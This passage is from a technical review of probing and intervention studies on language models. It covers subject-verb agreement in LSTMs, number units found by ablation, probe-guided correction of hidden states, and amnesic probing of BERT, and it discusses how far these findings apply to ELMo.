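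The LSTM did well when the subject was next to its verb and close to chance when a phrase or clause came between them. In sentences like "The authors that the minister likes laugh", it preferred the correct verb form only 18% of the time, so the nearer noun usually determined its choice. Training on supertags helped with several constructions, so the LSTM architecture could represent more grammar than it had learned from word prediction.

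These scores are hard to reconcile with another test of the same design. In Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Gulordava and colleagues' own LSTM averaged about 94% on sentences such as "The boy near the cars greets the guy". Part of the gap may come from scoring, since Lakretz and colleagues compared only the two verb forms, whereas whole-sentence probabilities also include whatever follows the verb. The choice of verbs probably also contributes. Even in the simplest sentences, Marvin and Linzen's LSTM was right 100% of the time with "is" and "are" but only 60% of the time with "swims". *Refining Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models* (2021) reports more generally that language models did poorly on agreement with unlikely verbs, but that the verbs they were likely to produce usually had the correct form.

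Sentence pairs have since become a standard test of grammar. *MultiBLiMP 1.0* (2025) generates them for many languages from text annotated with Universal Dependencies. But the pairs test a model's output, so they can't show which layer or which information produced it.

### Recurrence and self-attention

Tran, Bisazza and Monz (2018), in *The Importance of Being Recurrent for Modeling Hierarchical Structure*, tested whether a model's accuracy on subject-verb agreement depends on its architecture. They trained an LSTM and a Transformer on a tenth of Linzen and colleagues' data and searched for the best settings for each. The two predicted words about equally well, with perplexities of 67.1 for the LSTM and 69.1 for the Transformer. Both were accurate on agreement, but the LSTM was consistently better, and its accuracy fell less as more words or attractors came between the subject and the verb.

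Self-attention can reach the subject in one step, so lack of access doesn't explain the Transformer's difficulty. In a version trained directly on verb number, some attention heads (the parts of a layer that compute separate sets of attention weights) often gave the subject the most weight, though less often the farther away it was. Tran and colleagues suggest that an LSTM learns the structure of its input better because it has to compress everything into one state.

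They also trained both networks to identify the logical relation between two formulas built from "and", "or" and "not". The networks did equally well after training on formulas of all lengths, but the LSTM generalised better from short formulas to long ones. The models were small and had little training data, so the results don't support a general ranking of the architectures.

### Correcting an LSTM's hidden states

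Using a probe to change the network can connect probing results to the network's behaviour. *Under the Hood* (Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues, 2018) did this with Gulordava and colleagues' English LSTM. It first trained probes to predict whether a sentence's main verb was singular or plural from the network's state at each word. When the LSTM went on to choose the right verb form, probes on its memory cells averaged 76% accuracy in the first contextual layer and 91% in the second, compared with 58% and 65% when it chose the wrong form. In the sentences it got wrong, the probes were already less accurate at the subject, before any attractor had appeared.

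This suggested correcting the network at the subject. The procedure has three steps:

1. Stop the LSTM just after the subject and apply a trained probe $g$ to its state $\mathbf h$.
2. Measure the probe's error $E$ against the correct number $z$, and move the state a little in the direction that reduces the error:

$$\mathbf h\leftarrow\mathbf h-\eta\,\nabla_{\mathbf h}E\big(g(\mathbf h),z\big),\qquad \eta=0.5.$$

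3. Let the LSTM process the rest of the sentence normally, and compare its probabilities for the two verb forms.

Giulianelli and colleagues corrected the hidden states and memory cells of both layers. In "An official estimate issued in 2003 suggests", the LSTM had given "suggest" a slightly higher probability than "suggests". After the correction, it gave "suggests" a clearly higher probability, while its probabilities for the words in between hardly changed. Accuracy rose from 78.1% to 85.4% on the original sentences and from 70.7% to 75.6% on the nonsense sentences.

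The first of these gains is only three of the 41 original sentences. The second is more reliable, at 18 of 369. The correction also gives the network the right answer, so the higher accuracy doesn't mean that the LSTM already had this information. The experiment does suggest that later steps of the network respond to the same features that the probe uses. The study didn't test a change of equal size in a random direction, which would have been a useful control.

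### Removing single units

Lakretz and colleagues studied the same LSTM without using a probe to choose where to intervene. They set each of its 1,300 units to zero in turn and repeated the agreement test. Units 776 and 988, both in the second contextual layer, stood out. The table gives accuracy in percent, with a dash where accuracy fell by less than 10 points.

| Test sentences | Intact | Without unit 776 | Without unit 988 |
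|---|---|---|---|
| The boy greets | 100 | – | – |
| The boys near the car greet | 92.0 | 48.0 | – |
| The boy near the cars greets | 87.2 | – | 54.2 |
| The boys near the car kindly greet | 99.2 | 63.7 | – |
| The boy near the cars kindly greets | 91.2 | – | 54.0 |
| Linzen and colleagues' Wikipedia sentences | 93.9 | 75.3 | – |

Unit 776 therefore carries grammatical number when the subject is plural, and unit 988 does so when it is singular. Neither is needed when the verb is close to its subject. Lakretz and colleagues found ten other units in the same layer that encode the number of the most recent noun, and removing them reduced accuracy on the easy sentences.

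The way the two long-distance units keep their information follows from the equation for an LSTM's memory cell:

$$C_t=f_t\,C_{t-1}+i_t\,\tilde C_t.$$

Here $C_t$ is the content of the cell after word $t$, $\tilde C_t$ is the candidate new content, and $f_t$ and $i_t$ are the forget and input gates, which range from 0 to 1. At "boys", the input gate of unit 776 opens and the cell stores "plural". During "near the car", the forget gate stays close to 1 and the input gate close to 0, so $C_t\approx C_{t-1}$ and "car" can't overwrite the stored number, which is still in the cell when the network has to predict the verb.

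To find what controls the number units' gates, Lakretz and colleagues trained a probe, a linear regression that predicts each word's depth in the syntax tree, and examined the units it weighted most heavily. One of them, unit 1150, stays active from the subject to its verb, even across a clause with another verb in it. Its connections to the two number units are unusually strong, and they push the forget gates open and the input gates shut. Removing all the heavily weighted units lowered accuracy on sentences with attractors, though in one condition the effect narrowly missed statistical significance. Removing unit 1150 alone did not consistently reduce accuracy to chance, so the evidence for its particular role is mainly its activity and connections.

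The main findings held when Lakretz and colleagues retrained the LSTM from different random initial weights. The network probably does not rely only on shortcuts such as copying the grammatical number of the first noun, because the number it stores depends on a unit that tracks the sentence's structure.

They also complicate the claim that syntax belongs in the lower contextual layer. Probes for parts of speech and dependencies usually did better on ELMo's first layer, but in this LSTM the units that matter for agreement are in the second layer. Both results can be right, because the probes tested for information about words the network had already processed, whereas agreement concerns a word it has yet to predict. Lakretz and colleagues point out that information about grammatical number has to reach the output directly. Grammar can therefore be easiest to recover from one layer even if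 the network applies it in another.

### Information that training doesn't require

For number agreement, a probe found something the network uses. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, constructed a case in which a probe found something the network did not need. They trained networks on textual entailment, using only pairs of sentences whose main verbs were both in the past tense. Because tense was the same in every example, it could not help with the task.

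A probe recovered tense with 82.8% accuracy from the sentence vectors of a bidirectional LSTM trained on sentence pairs in which tense did not vary. After training on the same number of ordinary pairs, in which tense varied, accuracy was 82.9%. Results were similar for whether the subject and the object were singular or plural. Most of this information came from the GloVe vectors that the networks started with. When training began from random word vectors, accuracy on tense fell to about 63% with either kind of data, still above the 50% expected from guessing.

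Ravichander and colleagues then used artificial strings to rule out any influence of real language. The network had to decide whether two strings began with the same letter, "a" or "b", and the researchers inserted the letter "c" into half of the strings at random. A probe detected the "c" from the network's vectors with accuracy far above chance, though the accuracy was lower when the vectors were small. A network with spare capacity can apparently keep information that its task doesn't require.

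The same could happen in ELMo, whose contextual layers may pass on grammatical information from layer 0 whether or not they need it. But nobody can repeat the tense experiment exactly with a language model, because almost every property of a sentence helps at least slightly to predict its words. To test whether a language model uses a property, researchers have to remove that property from the vectors after training.

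### Removing a property from BERT

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, developed a method for this and applied it to the last layer of the 12-layer BERT. They trained a linear probe for a property such as part of speech, then removed the directions it relied on. For a single direction $\mathbf w$, the new vector is

$$\mathbf h'=\mathbf h-\frac{\mathbf w^{\top}\mathbf h}{\mathbf w^{\top}\mathbf w}\,\mathbf w.$$

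If $\mathbf h=(3,4)$ and $\mathbf w=(1,0)$, removing the component of $\mathbf h$ along $\mathbf w$ leaves $(0,4)$. A new probe may still find the property in other directions, so they repeated the procedure until a linear probe did no better than always guessing the most common label. They then measured how well BERT predicted words from the remaining representation.

Removing many directions damages a vector whatever they encode, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions as a control. The table shows the results when words were masked, as in BERT's training. With intact vectors, BERT predicted 57.0% of the words correctly in the data for the first three properties and 57.7% in the data for the others.

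| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Words predicted, random removal | Words predicted, property removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 71.2 | 820 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 78.3 | 675 | 24.7 | 6.0 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 84.4 | 240 | 54.6 | 33.3 |
| Named entities | 90.7 | 95 | 56.9 | 48.4 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.5 | 35 | 57.5 | 56.9 |
| End of a phrase | 83.2 | 52 | 57.3 | 56.2 |

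The row for the 12 coarse parts of speech provides the clearest evidence of use. Removing part of speech lowered accuracy by 24 points, while random removal lowered it by about two. The row for dependencies is uninformative because the procedure erased all 768 dimensions of BERT's vectors. For unmasked words, accuracy was 7.1% after removing dependency labels and 12.3% after random removal, which is weak support for Elazar and colleagues' conclusion that dependencies matter for word prediction.

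A linear probe on BERT's representations identifies whether a word starts a phrase with 85.5% accuracy, compared with 59.3% for always giving the more common answer, yet removing information about phrase boundaries hardly affects BERT's predictions. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT uses this information in earlier layers and no longer needs it at the last. An intervention at the last layer can only show what the final prediction step depends on.

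They also report that a property's probe accuracy was unrelated to its importance for prediction, with a rank correlation close to zero. But with only six properties, the correlation would have had to be nearly 0.9 to be statistically significant, so the phrase boundaries are better evidence for their point.

Their removal procedure turned out to be too destructive. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) repeated the experiment on masked words with two more targeted methods. After one of them, mean projection, word prediction accuracy was 44.6%, 34.2% and 48.6% for three properties, apparently the dependency labels and the two sets of parts of speech. After the original procedure, it was 17.0%, 13.9% and 33.3%. For the first two properties, random removal by the original procedure lowered accuracy even more than removing the property did.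 With mean projection, random removal changed accuracy by only about 0.3 points, so the losses of 8 to 23 points are much easier to attribute to the properties themselves. BERT appears to use this grammatical information, but less heavily than the first results suggested.

### The networks behind the evidence

None of these experiments used ELMo itself.

| Test | Network | How close it is to ELMo |
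|---|---|---|
| Agreement in Wikipedia sentences (Linzen and colleagues) | Google's two-layer LSTM | The larger model that ELMo's design came from |
| Nonsense sentences, corrected states, removed units | Gulordava and colleagues' two-layer LSTM | Same number of contextual layers, but smaller and without character input |
| Sentence pairs (Marvin and Linzen) | The same design, trained again | As above |
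| LSTM against self-attention (Tran and colleagues) | Small LSTM and Transformer | Word prediction on much less text |
| Useless properties (Ravichander and colleagues) | Encoders for textual entailment | Different training task |
| Removed properties (Elazar and colleagues) | BERT | Different architecture and training task |

The LSTM language models in the table process text only from left to right. ELMo's left-to-right half does too, so it may well have a similar mechanism for agreement. But its residual connection gives the output direct access to the first contextual layer, so the number units could be in a different layer in ELMo.

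Evidence from probing, behaviour and intervention agrees best on grammatical number, where all three kinds come from a single LSTM. Probes recover the number more accurately when the LSTM then chooses the right verb, and altering its states or removing its units changes that choice. In BERT, probing and intervention agree on parts of speech but disagree on phrase boundaries, at least at the last layer. None of these interventions covers coreference or word sense, on which the claim about semantics in the upper layers depends.

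Whether ELMo uses the information it encodes matters more for claims about what models learn from predicting words than for ELMo's practical value. Ravichander and colleagues note that probing is still informative when another system uses a network's vectors as input. A question-answering system trained on ELMo's vectors can learn to use the grammatical information in them even if ELMo's own predictions never depended on it.
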